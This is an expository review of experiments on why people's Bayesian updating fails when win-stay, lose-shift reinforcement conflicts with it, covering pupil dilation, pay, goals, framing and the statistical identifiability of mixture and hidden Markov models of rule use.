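If higher pay does not reduce errors, either people are not trying harder or their effort is not helping. An experiment published in 2021 tried to find out which by measuring pupil dilation, which increases with mental effort, for example when people do harder multiplications. The analysis covered 58 of the 60 students recruited at the University of Cologne. Each student played 128 rounds of the urn task. A winning ball paid 3 cents in half of the rounds and 12 cents in the other half, in an unpredictable order, and the screen showed the prize at the start of each round.

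An eye tracker measured pupil size 250 times a second. The experimenters calculated dilation relative to a baseline just before the event of interest and expressed it in standard deviations of each student's pupil size.

| Measure | 3 cents | 12 cents | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors after a win, conflict | 38.9% | 37.8% | no |
| Errors after a loss, conflict | 39.2% | 41.8% | no |
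| Errors, alignment | 2.6% | 2.5% | no |
| Free first draws from the left urn | 20.6% | 15.6% | no |
| Peak dilation, all rounds | 0.99 | 1.10 | yes |
| Peak dilation, conflict | 1.08 | 1.23 | yes |
| Peak dilation, alignment | 0.96 | 1.05 | yes |
| Mean dilation after the first ball | 0.172 | 0.205 | yes |
| Mean dilation after the second ball | 0.011 | 0.017 | no |

Students' pupils widened more when the prize was larger, but their error rates stayed near 40% when Bayesian updating and reinforcement favored different choices. The experimenters conclude that higher pay increased effort and that some of this effort went into reinforcement. They call this the "reinforcement paradox".

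Pupils also widen with excitement, so the experimenters compared the two balls in each round. The second ball pays as much as the first, but the round then ends and the player has nothing left to work out. If excitement about money caused the dilation, it should have been similar after both balls. The dilation was more than ten times as large after the first ball, and it depended on pay only after that ball.

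This argument works better for dilation in general than for the effect of pay. The difference in dilation between 3 and 12 cents was 0.033 after the first ball and 0.006 after the second, but the drop was not significant at the 5% level even in a one-sided test (p = 0.069). Pupil size also began to differ with pay soon after students saw the prize, before they had any evidence to think about. It rose with pay in alignment rounds too, where the right urn had already revealed the state. Some of the effect may therefore be general alertness.

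Students also had to wait 2.5 seconds after seeing the first ball before they could choose again, longer than the median of about 1.6 seconds for a conflict decision in the earlier Cologne experiment. About three quarters of second choices came within 0.7 seconds of the end of the wait, so many students had probably decided before it ended. Neither the time to think nor the payment removed the errors.

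### Who benefits from trying harder

Across all 58 students, those whose pupils responded more to pay did not improve more with pay (correlation 0.09). The experimenters then split the students at the median error rate in conflict, as Achtziger and colleagues had done in the EEG study, and called the 29 with fewer errors "rational" and the other 29 "intuitive". In the low-error half, students whose pupils widened more under high pay also improved more (correlation 0.49, p = 0.007). In the high-error half, the correlation was −0.17 and not significant.

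The correlation of 0.49 is imprecise because it comes from only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.73. However, the difference between the halves seems to be more than one correlation passing the significance threshold and the other missing it, since a standard comparison puts the two about two and a half standard errors apart. The experimenters also had a precedent for splitting at the median, which makes it less likely that they tried several divisions and kept the best.

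The split also treats two students on either side of the median as different types even if they differ by a single error. It uses the same choices to form the groups and to measure improvement, and someone who always follows win-stay, lose-shift shows no change in accuracy whatever their pupils do. The label "intuitive" is a guess, since a student may make many errors because of reinforcement or because of a wrong calculation. The correlation means that students in the low-error half who responded more to pay did better than those who responded less, not that the half as a whole did better with higher pay.

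The extra money also gave students very little reason to calculate. In a conflict decision, the correct urn's probability of winning is higher than the other urn's by 1/9, so choosing it is worth an extra third of a cent when the prize is 3 cents and an extra 1.3 cents when it is 12. If the kinds of first draw were evenly spread over the two prizes, each student faced about 21 conflict decisions at the higher prize. With an error rate of 40%, avoiding all those errors would have earned about 11 cents. A student could reasonably be more interested in a 12-cent ball than a 3-cent ball and still not think the arithmetic worthwhile. The result therefore does not show what people would do if mistakes cost them much more, such as a month's rent.

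Much larger sums can cause a different problem. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives* (Chib, De Martino and colleagues, 2012) found that people did better on a skill task as pay rose, until very high pay made them worse. The drop was larger for people with stronger loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Fear of losing a large prize is unlikely to explain problems that occur with a 12-cent prize.

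### Goals and if-then plans

Researchers have also tried to weaken reinforcement without changing the pay. *Reinforcement, Rationality, and Intentions* (Hügelschäfer and Achtziger, 2017) reports three experiments on a task where Bayes' rule and reinforcement conflicted. The researchers asked some people to adopt a goal, such as analysing the feedback carefully, and others to adopt a goal and a plan for reaching it. Such plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, have the form "if this happens, then I will do that" and are supposed to make people respond to the cue almost automatically.

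| What people did | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| Followed an instruction to analyse the feedback | no benefit |
| Adopted analysing the feedback as a goal, with or without a plan | more in line with Bayes' rule |
| Adopted the goal of suppressing disappointment after a loss | no benefit |
| Added an if-then plan to the goal of suppressing disappointment | more reinforcement |
| Adopted the goal of keeping cool after a loss, with or without a plan | more in line with Bayes' rule |

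Telling people to analyse the feedback did not help unless they adopted it as their own goal, which suggests that not knowing what to do isn't the only obstacle. The plan to suppress disappointment may have backfired because people have to watch for disappointment to suppress it, and so pay more attention to losses. Keeping cool gives them something else to do.

If goals helped by making reinforcement determine fewer responses, people should also have become slower. In the worked example, lowering Δ from 0.50 to 0.25 cuts errors when the two processes conflict from 60% to 45% and raises the average response time from 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. But Li, Hügelschäfer and Achtziger (2019) note in *A self-regulatory approach to rational decisions* that the goals and plans changed people's choices without changing their decision times. The experiments may have been too small to detect a delay, or people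 who had a goal may have prepared a quick response, such as "black means switch", and done no more calculation than before.

### Mindsets and self-control

Li and colleagues tested a less direct method with 125 students. Before the urn task, some students planned when, where and how they would carry out five to seven steps towards a personal goal. This puts people in an implemental mindset, a focus on getting something done. Others weighed the pros and cons of an unresolved personal decision (a deliberative mindset) or described an ordinary day (a neutral one). A baseline group started the urn task straight away. None of the exercises mentioned urns, so any effect had to carry over to the urn task.

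Students in the implemental mindset made errors in 29.8% of conflict decisions, compared with 47.9% in the baseline group, 46.4% in the deliberative group and 43.2% in the neutral group. The deliberative mindset therefore left the error rate close to baseline. The abstract states that the implemental mindset reduced errors relative to all three other groups, but after correction for multiple comparisons, none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. The p-value was 0.085 for the comparisons with the baseline and deliberative groups and 0.245 for the comparison with the neutral group.

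An earlier experiment in Li's dissertation, with the same four conditions and 122 students, gives more reason for caution. Li had predicted the opposite result. She expected the deliberative mindset to reduce errors by making people open to all the information, and the implemental mindset to increase them by fixing attention on winning. Neither effect appeared, and the neutral group had the lowest error rate, but only after students had freely chosen to start with the left urn. That comparison had 13 to 17 people per group. Li suggested that an easy writing task had made the neutral group more confident. The neutral group did not have this advantage in the 2019 experiment.

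Li's dissertation also includes three experiments on self-control, which tested whether an exhausting first task would leave people less able to resist the impulse to follow a win. One group did a demanding version of the first task, and a control group did an easy one. The table gives error rates for decisions in which the two processes conflict.

| First task | After the demanding version | After the easy version | p |
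|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to words with an "e", with or without extra rules | 45.9% | 29.2% | 0.045 |
| Naming ink colours (Stroop) | 39.7% | 45.6% | 0.515 |
| Retyping a text, with or without leaving out every "e" and space | 38.5% | 40.7% | 0.885 |

Only the first experiment supports the prediction, and across all three the demanding version raised errors by an average of about three percentage points. The control groups did almost nothing special, yet their error rates ranged from 29% to 46%, a spread as wide as the gap between the implemental and baseline groups in the 2019 study. People differ so much on this task that groups of about 30 can differ widely by chance. With individual error rates this varied, a comparison of two groups of 31 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 21 percentage points.

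### Describing outcomes as losses

Making a failure feel worse should strengthen lose-shift. In the framing experiment, which Li's dissertation describes, half of the 62 students heard that they would earn 18 cents for each winning ball. The other half received 36 cents at the start of each round and lost 18 cents for each losing ball. Both groups earned 36 cents for two winning balls, 18 for one and nothing for none.

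When students had freely chosen the left urn and drawn a losing ball, those with the loss description wrongly switched 68.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the others. The description made no difference after forced draws from the left urn, or when Li combined free and forced draws. It also had no effect on errors after a win.

The gap of almost 40 points comes from only 28 students, 15 with the loss description and 13 with the gain description, because most students never lost after a free start on the left. Those who did had already made a mistake by starting there, so they may not be typical. Li suggests that people attach a special meaning to losses they bring on themselves. If the effect is real, a change in wording can strengthen reinforcement while the money and the evidence stay the same. The reinforcement paradox likewise requires higher pay to strengthen reinforcement.

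### Do people know the right answer?

A simpler explanation of the pay results is that people try harder but do not know how to solve the problem. They may arrive at win-stay, lose-shift by reasoning. After a black ball from the left urn, someone who reasons carefully but incompletely concludes that the left urn has become a better bet and stays with it, missing that the right urn has improved even more. After a white ball from the left urn, someone who still thinks of the right urn as an even bet will switch to it, without noticing that its chance of winning has fallen further than the left urn's.

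More effort would not help such a person, who would only repeat the same incomplete calculation more carefully. This explanation also fits the pupil results, since concentrating would help only the students in the low-error half, who would know the method. Reinforcement and misunderstanding therefore predict the same difference between the two halves.

If people err because they calculate incompletely, they should make the same errors when the first ball carries no win or loss, whereas errors caused by reinforcement should fall. When Charness and colleagues removed the payment and the win signal, errors after a winning colour halved, so about half of them seem to depend on the signal and not on ignorance. Errors after a losing colour did not fall, which is what incomplete calculation predicts.

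Groups of three made far fewer errors than individuals, which also suggests that misunderstanding matters. But Charness and colleagues tested groups only in treatments without the win signal, because they wanted to know how simple a problem must be for one person who understands it to convince the rest. The result does not show whether groups would also resist the temptation to stay with an urn that has just paid.

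The evidence on goals points the other way. A resolution to analyse the feedback does not teach anyone Bayes' rule, so people who benefited from one must already have been able to find the better urn at least some of the time. Both explanations are probably right for different people and different trials, with reinforcement mattering most after a win. Estimates in *Part-Time Bayesians*, based on choices alone, also indicate that higher pay increased reliance on reinforcement.

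An experiment that varies both pay and the win signal could distinguish between the explanations. If people are merely unwilling to think, higher pay should reduce errors with or without the signal. If they do not know the answer, higher pay should make little difference in either case. If pay strengthens both deliberation and reinforcement, it should reduce errors only when the signal is absent. Alós-Ferrer has planned a large online experiment that varies both pay and the signal. If it uses the same urns, however, the correct choice in a conflict decision would be worth less than 3 pence more than the wrong one, even at the top prize of 25 pence.

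## Estimating from choices which process a person used

Error rates and response times summarized over many trials can suggest that two processes compete, but they don't show how much a particular person relies on each. To estimate that, researchers list the rules people might follow, allow for mistakes, and look for the combination of rules that makes the person's choices most probable. This works only if different combinations lead to different choices.

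El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, applied an early version of the method to 257 students at four Californian colleges. Two bingo cages each held six balls. Cage A had four marked N and two marked G, and cage B had three of each. The students knew the chance that the experimenters would use cage A, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. They saw six draws from the selected cage, where each ball was put back before the next draw, and then said which cage they thought it was. Each student made between 14 and 21 of these decisions.

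Suppose the prior for cage A is 1/3 and four of the six balls are Ns. Cage A is 1.4 times as likely as B to produce that sample, so the odds on A rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and Bayes' rule still favours B. But the sample exactly matches the contents of A, so someone who judges by resemblance and ignores the prior will pick A. Students picked A in 38% of these cases.

El-Gamal and Grether described each rule by three cutoffs, one for each prior. A person following the rule chooses A if the number of Ns exceeds the cutoff. Bayes' rule has the cutoffs 4, 3 and 2. Judging by resemblance (representativeness) has 3, 3 and 3. Conservatism, which gives the prior too much weight, has 5, 3 and 1. They assumed that each student followed one rule throughout, but chose at random with probability ε. For any set of rules, they assigned each student to the rule that matched the most of that student's choices.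 They looked for the set with the fewest mismatches, with a penalty for each extra rule.

Bayes' rule fitted best when a single rule had to describe everybody. With a penalty for each extra rule, the best model had two: 162 students followed Bayes' rule and 95 followed representativeness. About 15% of choices departed from the rule assigned to the student. Adding conservatism as a third rule cut the Bayesian group to 120, so whether someone counts as a Bayesian depends partly on which other rules the model includes. In simulations with about as many decisions per person, the method put roughly 15% of Bayesians in the wrong group.

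About half of the students could win a $10 bonus if one randomly selected answer was correct, and the rest received a flat fee. In the estimate with two rules, 68% of the bonus group followed Bayes' rule, compared with 58% of the flat-fee group, and the bonus group chose at random less often. Students did not learn their results until the end, so the bonus could not strengthen reinforcement from wins. The result therefore fits the idea that pay improves decisions when there is no feedback to reinforce choices.

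This method assumes that each student follows a single rule, so it cannot describe a person in whom two processes compete. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, inferred from the data how many rules people used and what those rules were, but they too sorted people into types, each with one rule.

### Three urns and four rules

In *Part-Time Bayesians*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani allow for the same person using several rules, including reinforcement. At the University of Cologne, 268 students played 60 rounds each. Each round, the computer picked one of three urns at random and drew two balls from it without replacement. Students bet on the colour of each ball before seeing it, and each correct bet paid the same amount. In half of the rounds, each urn held four balls, of which one, two or three were black, depending on the urn. In the other half, each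 urn held six balls, of which one, three or five were black.

The first bet is a coin toss, so only the second one matters. Suppose the first ball is black. In a four-ball round, this changes the probabilities of the three urns from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, because urns with more black balls are more likely to produce one. The chosen urn now has one black ball fewer, so

P(black next | black first) = 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 4/9

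In a six-ball round, the probabilities of the urns become 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and

P(black next | black first) = 1/9 × 0 + 3/9 × 2/5 + 5/9 × 4/5 = 26/45

The best second bet is therefore white with four balls and black with six. The missing ball matters more when the urn is small.

Reinforcement always favours the colour just drawn. If the ball is black, someone who bet on black does so again, and someone who bet on white switches to black. Under inertia, the person repeats the first bet. The fourth rule, which Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani call non-updating, accounts for the missing ball but still treats the three urns as equally likely, so it always favours the colour that was not drawn.

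| Second bet | Bayes' rule | Reinforcement | Inertia | Non-updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four balls, after a win | shift | stay | stay | shift |
| Four balls, after a loss | stay | shift | stay | stay |
| Six balls, after a win | stay | stay | stay | shift |
| Six balls, after a loss | shift | shift | stay | stay |

Students made the correct second bet 61% of the time. They were right in 58% of four-ball rounds, where Bayes' rule and reinforcement conflict, and in 64% of six-ball rounds, where the two agree, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The gap was about 43 points in Charness and Levin's strong-clue treatment. The three-urn task requires Bayes' rule in every round, so its small gap suggests that much of Charness and Levin's gap came from the difficulty of the left urn. But the average gap could also be small because some people chase the colour just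 drawn and others avoid it.

### Rule weights and error rates

To separate these tendencies, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani fitted a finite mixture model, which treats choices as coming from several unobserved rules and estimates the weight of each. A person uses rule k in any given round with probability η_k and then departs from it with probability ε_k. The probability of a particular second bet is

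P(bet) = sum over the four rules of η_k × (1 − ε_k if rule k favours the bet, otherwise ε_k)

Suppose someone uses Bayes' rule 60% of the time with 10% errors, and reinforcement 40% of the time with 20% errors. After winning the first bet in a four-ball round, this person correctly shifts with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Multiplying the probabilities of all 60 of the person's second bets gives the likelihood of their data, and a search algorithm looks for the weights and error rates that maximize it. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani did this separately for each person and labelled each by the rule with the largest weight. The search succeeded for 266 of the 268 people.

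| Rule with the largest weight | People | Share | Average weight in this group | Average error rate in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 130 | 49% | 97% | 12% |
| Reinforcement | 75 | 28% | 98% | 26% |
| Inertia | 44 | 17% | 85% | 42% |
| Non-updating | 17 | 6% | 88% | 35% |

Assigning each person to the rule that matches most of their bets, as El-Gamal and Grether did, gives different shares, with 32% of people under Bayes' rule, 29% under non-updating and only 23% under reinforcement. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani consider this method naive because it ignores errors and assumes that each person follows a single rule. They take the weights near 100% in the mixture as a sign that the mixture classifies people reliably.

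### Why the choices do not determine the weights

The mixture model does not use the order of the rounds. From a person's second bets in 60 rounds, it can use only how often the person stayed in each of the four situations in the first table. These four frequencies cannot determine the model's seven free parameters, which are four error rates and three weights (the fourth weight follows because the weights add up to one).

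In fact, the model uses only three quantities. Define the pull of a rule as

pull_k = η_k × (1 − 2ε_k)

A rule that a person uses 60% of the time with 25% errors has a pull of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A rule with a 50% error rate has no pull, however often the person uses it. The weights and error rates affect the predicted choices only through the pulls:

P(stay) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (pulls of the rules that favour staying − pulls of the rules that favour shifting)

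Non-updating always prescribes the opposite choice from reinforcement, so their pulls affect choices only through the difference between them. From choices, researchers can therefore estimate the pull of Bayes' rule, the pull of inertia, and the pull of reinforcement minus that of non-updating. They cannot tell from choices alone whether someone is a reinforcer who errs 80% of the time or a non-updater who errs 20% of the time.

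The two people below have different weights but the same pulls.

| | Weight of Bayes' rule | Error rate | Weight of reinforcement | Error rate | Correct, four balls | Correct, six balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 25% | 40% | 12.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Ben | 40% | 12.5% | 60% | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Under the model, Anna would be classified as a Bayesian and Ben as a reinforcer, yet any given series of bets is as likely from Anna as from Ben. Observing 6,000 rounds instead of 60 would therefore not help distinguish them. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, call a model unidentifiable when different parameters lead to the same distribution of data, so that the true ones cannot be recovered from data alone.

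When many sets of parameters fit equally well, the set that the search algorithm returns depends on where it started. A weight near 100% therefore doesn't show that the classification is reliable, because a smaller weight with fewer errors may fit just as well.

The choices still limit the possible weights. A rule's weight must be at least as large as its pull, so Anna uses Bayes' rule for between 30% and 70% of her bets and reinforcement for at least 30%. For the whole sample, the average pull of Bayes' rule is the accuracy in four-ball rounds plus the accuracy in six-ball rounds minus one, or about 0.22. The average pull of reinforcement exceeds that of non-updating by the difference between the two accuracies, or 0.06. Both calculations assume that people won and lost their first bets about equally often.

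Extra assumptions would make the weights identifiable. If the model included only Bayes' rule, reinforcement and inertia, and all three had the same error rate, the three pulls would determine the weights and that error rate. El-Gamal and Grether assumed a common error rate, and Masatlioglu and Vu assume in their basic model that deliberation never makes mistakes.

Another remedy is to have people keep the same rule for several choices in a row. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result by Blischke on mixtures of success rates, such as the unknown chances of heads for several kinds of coin. Recovering m rates requires at least 2m − 1 tosses of each coin picked. By that standard, four unknown rates require at least seven choices in the same situation under one rule. In the mixture in *Part-Time Bayesians*, the rule is drawn again for every choice.

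The figures for the Bayesian group also contradict each other. People who use Bayes' rule 97% of the time and err 12% of the time should be right on at least 85% of their second bets. According to an endnote in *Part-Time Bayesians*, this group was right in 55% of four-ball rounds and 65% of six-ball rounds. The other three groups together did no worse, with 60% correct at low pay and 64% at high pay. The lack of identification cannot explain the contradiction, because all the parameter values that fit equally well predict the same accuracy. Either the search did not reach the best fit or the paper misreports one of these figures.

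### Rules that change from round to round

In the mixture model, the probability of using a rule doesn't depend on what the person did in the previous round. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also fitted a hidden Markov model, in which that probability depends on the rule used last. The rule is hidden because the researcher sees only the bet. Neuroscientists use similar models for animals, and *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites applications to courting flies and to mice.

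The model needs a transition probability for every pair of rules, such as the probability of moving from Bayes' rule to reinforcement. That makes 12 free transition probabilities and four error rates for each person. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani estimated them with the Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard method, which works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for each parameter. They took theirs from the mixture model.
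2. Go through the rounds from first to last, working out how probable each rule is given the bets so far.
3. Go through them again from last to first, so that later bets also count. Together, the two passes give the probability of each rule in each round given all 60 bets.
4. Update the parameters. The new probability of moving from Bayes' rule to reinforcement is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of rounds under Bayes' rule. A rule's new error rate is the expected share of its rounds in which the bet departed from it.
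5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood hardly improves.

Suppose a person is equally likely to use Bayes' rule or reinforcement, with error rates of 10% and 20%. If they make the Bayesian bet in a four-ball round, where the two rules favour different bets, the probability that they used Bayes' rule rises from 50% to 82% (0.45 / 0.55). If they keep the same rule from one round to the next 80% of the time, they have a 69% chance of using Bayes' rule for the next bet. In a six-ball round, where both rules favour the same bet, making that bet would raise the probability only from 50% to 53% (0.45 / 0.85).

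The transition probabilities determine how often a person uses each rule in the long run. On average, people used Bayes' rule in 43% of rounds, reinforcement in 35%, inertia in 15% and non-updating in 8%. Everyone classified by the mixture model kept the same label, but the weights were much less extreme. The Bayesian group used Bayes' rule in 65% of rounds and reinforcement in 30%, so Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani describe even these people as part-time Bayesians.

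### Whether the order of choices helps

The order of choices can provide information that the mixture model does not use. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that three consecutive observations are enough to identify a hidden Markov model under two conditions. No hidden state's pattern of behaviour can be a weighted combination of the other states' patterns, and the transition matrix must have full rank, which means that no row of transition probabilities can be a weighted combination of the other rows. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives an example in which the transition matrix lacks full rank and two different sets of states produce the same data.

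The first condition fails within each half of the experiment, because students played 30 rounds of one kind and then 30 of the other. Bayes' rule always favours the same bet as non-updating in the four-ball half and the same bet as reinforcement in the six-ball half. Combining the halves may restore some of the missing information, but the theorem does not cover a task that changes halfway through.

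The second condition comes close to failing. The table shows the average transition probabilities.

| Rule in the last round | Bayes' rule next | Reinforcement next | Inertia next | Non-updating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 42.8% | 34.7% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Reinforcement | 42.6% | 34.9% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
| Inertia | 42.3% | 35.5% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Non-updating | 42.6% | 34.8% | 14.9% | 7.7% |

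On average, knowing which rule a person used in one round hardly helps predict which they will use in the next. If the rows of a person's transition matrix were identical, the hidden Markov model would reduce to the mixture model and have the same identification problem.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) reply in *Online Appendix for “Part-Time Bayesians”* that averages can hide individual patterns. They measured the largest distance between any two rows of each person's table. This distance is zero if the rows are identical and cannot exceed 1.41. Across people, the median was 0.16 and the highest was 0.66.

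The argument is right in principle, but the tables the paper prints for four people don't support it well. In each table, the row that stands out belongs to a rule the person hardly used. The person with the highest distance used non-updating in an estimated 0.7% of rounds, less than one round out of 60, and this person's rows for Bayes' rule and reinforcement are nearly identical. For the other three people, the row that stands out belongs to inertia, which they used in about two or three rounds. Estimates based on so few rounds would differ from the other rows by chance. One could test for this by measuring the same distances in simulated people who choose a new rule at random each time.

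Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani did simulate such people for another purpose, to check whether their method recovers known parameters. Their 268 simulated people used all four rules equally often, and the method estimated 29% for Bayes' rule and 23% to 24% for each of the others. This is a weak test, because a procedure that ignored the data and treated the rules alike would also return about 25% for each. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes a stricter test, in which the researcher simulates choices using the parameters estimated for real participants, fits the model to the simulated choices, and checks whether the fit recovers the original parameters. Applying this test to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's method would probably show whether it can tell Anna from Ben.

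In the appendix, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani penalise extra parameters when they compare models, but they do not discuss whether one person's choices can determine all seven parameters of the main mixture. Their comparisons show how much the classification depends on the list of rules. When they replaced inertia and non-updating with a single rule that chooses at random, 49% of people were classified as reinforcers and 35% as Bayesians, which reverses the order of the two largest groups. They prefer the version with four rules because its weights are closer to 100%, but high weights do not show that a classification is right.

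They also compared mixtures of rules that assumed people applied the rules without error, treating all choices as if they came from one person. A mixture of only Bayes' rule and reinforcement gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. But both rules give the correct bet in six-ball rounds, so this model would never predict a wrong one. Students bet wrong in 36% of these rounds, which should give the model a likelihood of zero. The appendix reports a log-likelihood of −11,145.7, almost exactly what tossing a coin for all 16,080 bets would give (−11,145.8). The calculation must differ from its description, so it adds no support for the main results.

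### Higher pay and reliance on reinforcement

Students earned 18 cents for each correct bet in some sessions and 30 cents in others. In the mixture model, pay had no reliable effect on how many people followed each rule, but in the hidden Markov model it had several effects on how often people used each rule.

| Group | Rule | 18 cents | 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Reinforcement | 32% | 38% |
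| Everyone | Bayes' rule | 44% | 41% |
| Mostly Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule | 70% | 60% |
| Mostly reinforcement | Reinforcement | 55% | 65% |
| Mostly inertia | Bayes' rule | 15% | 25% |
| Mostly non-updating | Bayes' rule | 10% | 15% |

All of these differences except the second are significant. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani see a possible sign of the reinforcement paradox here, but conclude that higher pay also motivates people who would otherwise follow neither main rule.

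The significance tests give suspiciously strong results. Each test ranks everyone in a group by their estimated share of a rule and compares the ranks at the two levels of pay. For the Bayesian group, the test statistic is 9.83, the highest value possible with 130 people, so every Bayesian on low pay had a higher estimated share of Bayes' rule than every Bayesian on high pay. The estimates for Bayes' rule at the two levels of pay do not overlap in the other three groups either.

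Data from 60 bets could hardly produce such a clean split. If researchers could see which rule decided each bet, chance alone would still make a person's share vary by about six percentage points. Yet within each pay level, the Bayesians' estimated shares have a standard deviation of less than two points. Even among the simulated people in the appendix, who all behaved alike, the transition probabilities had standard deviations of 10 to 13 points. The estimates therefore probably depend more on the procedure, perhaps on its starting values, than on what each person did.

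Even the direction of the effect of pay is uncertain. The paper reports 128 people in the low-pay group and 140 in the high-pay group, but its overall averages fit the group averages only if these sizes are swapped. The overall share of reinforcement, for example, is 34.9%. The group shares of 31.79% for low pay and 38.30% for high pay average to that figure if 140 people were on low pay, but to 35.2% if 128 were. The average accuracy and the percentages in the mixture classification point to the same swap. This doesn't matter if only the group sizes were mixed up, but if the group labels were, every effect of pay in the paper runs the other way. The paper's data files should settle the question.

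The data could also support a test that doesn't require estimating weights. If higher pay makes people rely more on reinforcement, it should widen the accuracy gap between six-ball and four-ball rounds. However, the paper reports accuracy by pay only for all rounds combined. It was 62.5% for low pay and 59.8% for high pay, and the difference was not significant.

### Faster decisions with higher pay

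Higher pay seems to have cut the average response time from 3.4 seconds to 1.6 seconds, and the drop was about the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani attribute the faster decisions at high pay to the chronometric effect, the tendency to decide faster when the options differ more in value. A larger prize widens the difference in value between a right and a wrong bet. In a four-ball round, for example, the correct bet is worth 2 cents more than the wrong one at low pay and 3.3 cents more at high pay. That increase seems small to have halved response times. Easier choices should also be more accurate, but accuracy did not rise.

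More frequent use of a fast reinforcement process cannot explain the drop either. Even if reinforcement took no time, a rise in its share from 32% to 38% would shorten the average decision by only about a tenth. If the labels of the two groups were swapped by mistake, higher pay would have made people slower, as in the experiment with seven-sided and nine-sided shapes that Osborn Popp cites.

*Part-Time Bayesians* compares response times between levels of pay and types of people, but not between errors and correct bets. That comparison would help identify which process a person used, because Anna and Ben make the same choices but could differ in speed. If reinforcement is the faster process, Ben, who uses it more, should respond faster on average.

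### Other reasons to bet on the colour just drawn

Even if the weights were identifiable, a person who bets on the colour just drawn might not be following reinforcement. Someone who updates perfectly but forgets that the first ball is gone would, after a black ball, calculate the probability of another as 7/12 in a four-ball round and 35/54 in a six-ball round, and bet on black in both. Under the model, this careless Bayesian would look like a perfect reinforcer. The experimenters used control questions to make sure that people knew the ball stayed out, but knowing this is easier than including it in the calculation. Having people watch the first ball without betting on it would remove reinforcement but not this mistake.

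Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, points out that different biases in updating can lead to the same reported beliefs, so researchers who leave one out of a model may attribute its effects to another. In his experiment, people saw balls drawn from an urn of unknown composition and reported how likely they thought each possible share of red balls was. These full distributions contain more information than a single bet. The most common bias among individuals was the hot-hand fallacy, reading too much into a run of the same outcome. When he accounted for such effects of the order of draws, fewer people seemed to overreact to evidence in general. A similar belief that colours repeat could make people bet on the colour just drawn even if they didn't care about winning.

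Reinforcement may consist of two habits, repeating a choice after a win (win-stay) and changing it after a loss (lose-shift). *Tracking subjects’ strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution* describes a method that updates the probability of each strategy after every choice, and reports that humans, monkeys and rats use these two habits independently. In the three-urn task, someone might always repeat a winning bet but toss a coin after a loss. The mixture model would fit these choices perfectly by treating the person as following reinforcement in half of the rounds and inertia in the other half.

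## Combining Bayesian and reinforcement learning over many trials

In the urn experiments, the computer picked a new state or a new urn for every round, so the results of one round did not help in the next. Gamblers, by contrast, can play the same machine hundreds of times, learning more about it from each result. Models of learning represent this by giving each option a running value and revising it after each outcome. The deliberative and reinforcement processes revise this value differently.

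### Two ways to revise a value

Suppose the reinforcement process attaches a value Q to a slot machine. After a play with outcome r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the value changes as follows:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term r − Q is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines what fraction of this error is added to Q. Psychologists call this update the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after the two researchers who published it in 1972.

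A Bayesian gambler instead keeps a probability distribution over the machine's unknown chance of paying. If every chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, the posterior belief has a mean of

(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

After 7 wins and 3 losses, the Bayesian estimate is 8/12, or 0.667. Suppose Q is also 0.667 and the next play on the machine is a loss. The Bayesian estimate falls to 8/13, or 0.615. With a learning rate of 0.3, Q falls to 0.467.

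Like the reinforcement learning estimate, the Bayesian estimate moves towards each new outcome by a fraction of the gap between them. For the Bayesian estimate, that fraction is 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of earlier plays, so it is 1/3 on the first play, 1/13 on the eleventh and 1/103 on the hundred and first. The Bayesian gambler gives every outcome the same weight, so each new one changes the estimate less. A constant learning rate gives recent outcomes more weight: at a rate of 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and an outcome ten plays further back less than 0.01.

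For this reason, the order of wins and losses affects Q but not the Bayesian estimate. If Q starts at 0.5, seven wins followed by three losses leave it at 0.33, while three losses followed by seven wins leave it at 0.93. The Bayesian estimate is 0.667 in both cases. With a learning rate of 1, Q equals the last outcome, and the gambler behaves much like someone using a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

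A constant learning rate is a mistake only if the machine's odds never change. If the casino sometimes resets its machines, old results are misleading, and a Bayesian who knows this will also discount them. Someone who reacts strongly to the latest outcome may therefore be using reinforcement learning or may be a Bayesian who expects the odds to change.

### Blending values or selecting a process

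The simplest way to combine the two values is a weighted average:

V = w × (Bayesian estimate) + (1 − w) × Q

Here w is 1 for a pure Bayesian and 0 for a pure reinforcement learner. Researchers usually turn values into choices with the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing machine 1 over machine 2 is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

When β is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they pick the machine with the higher value.

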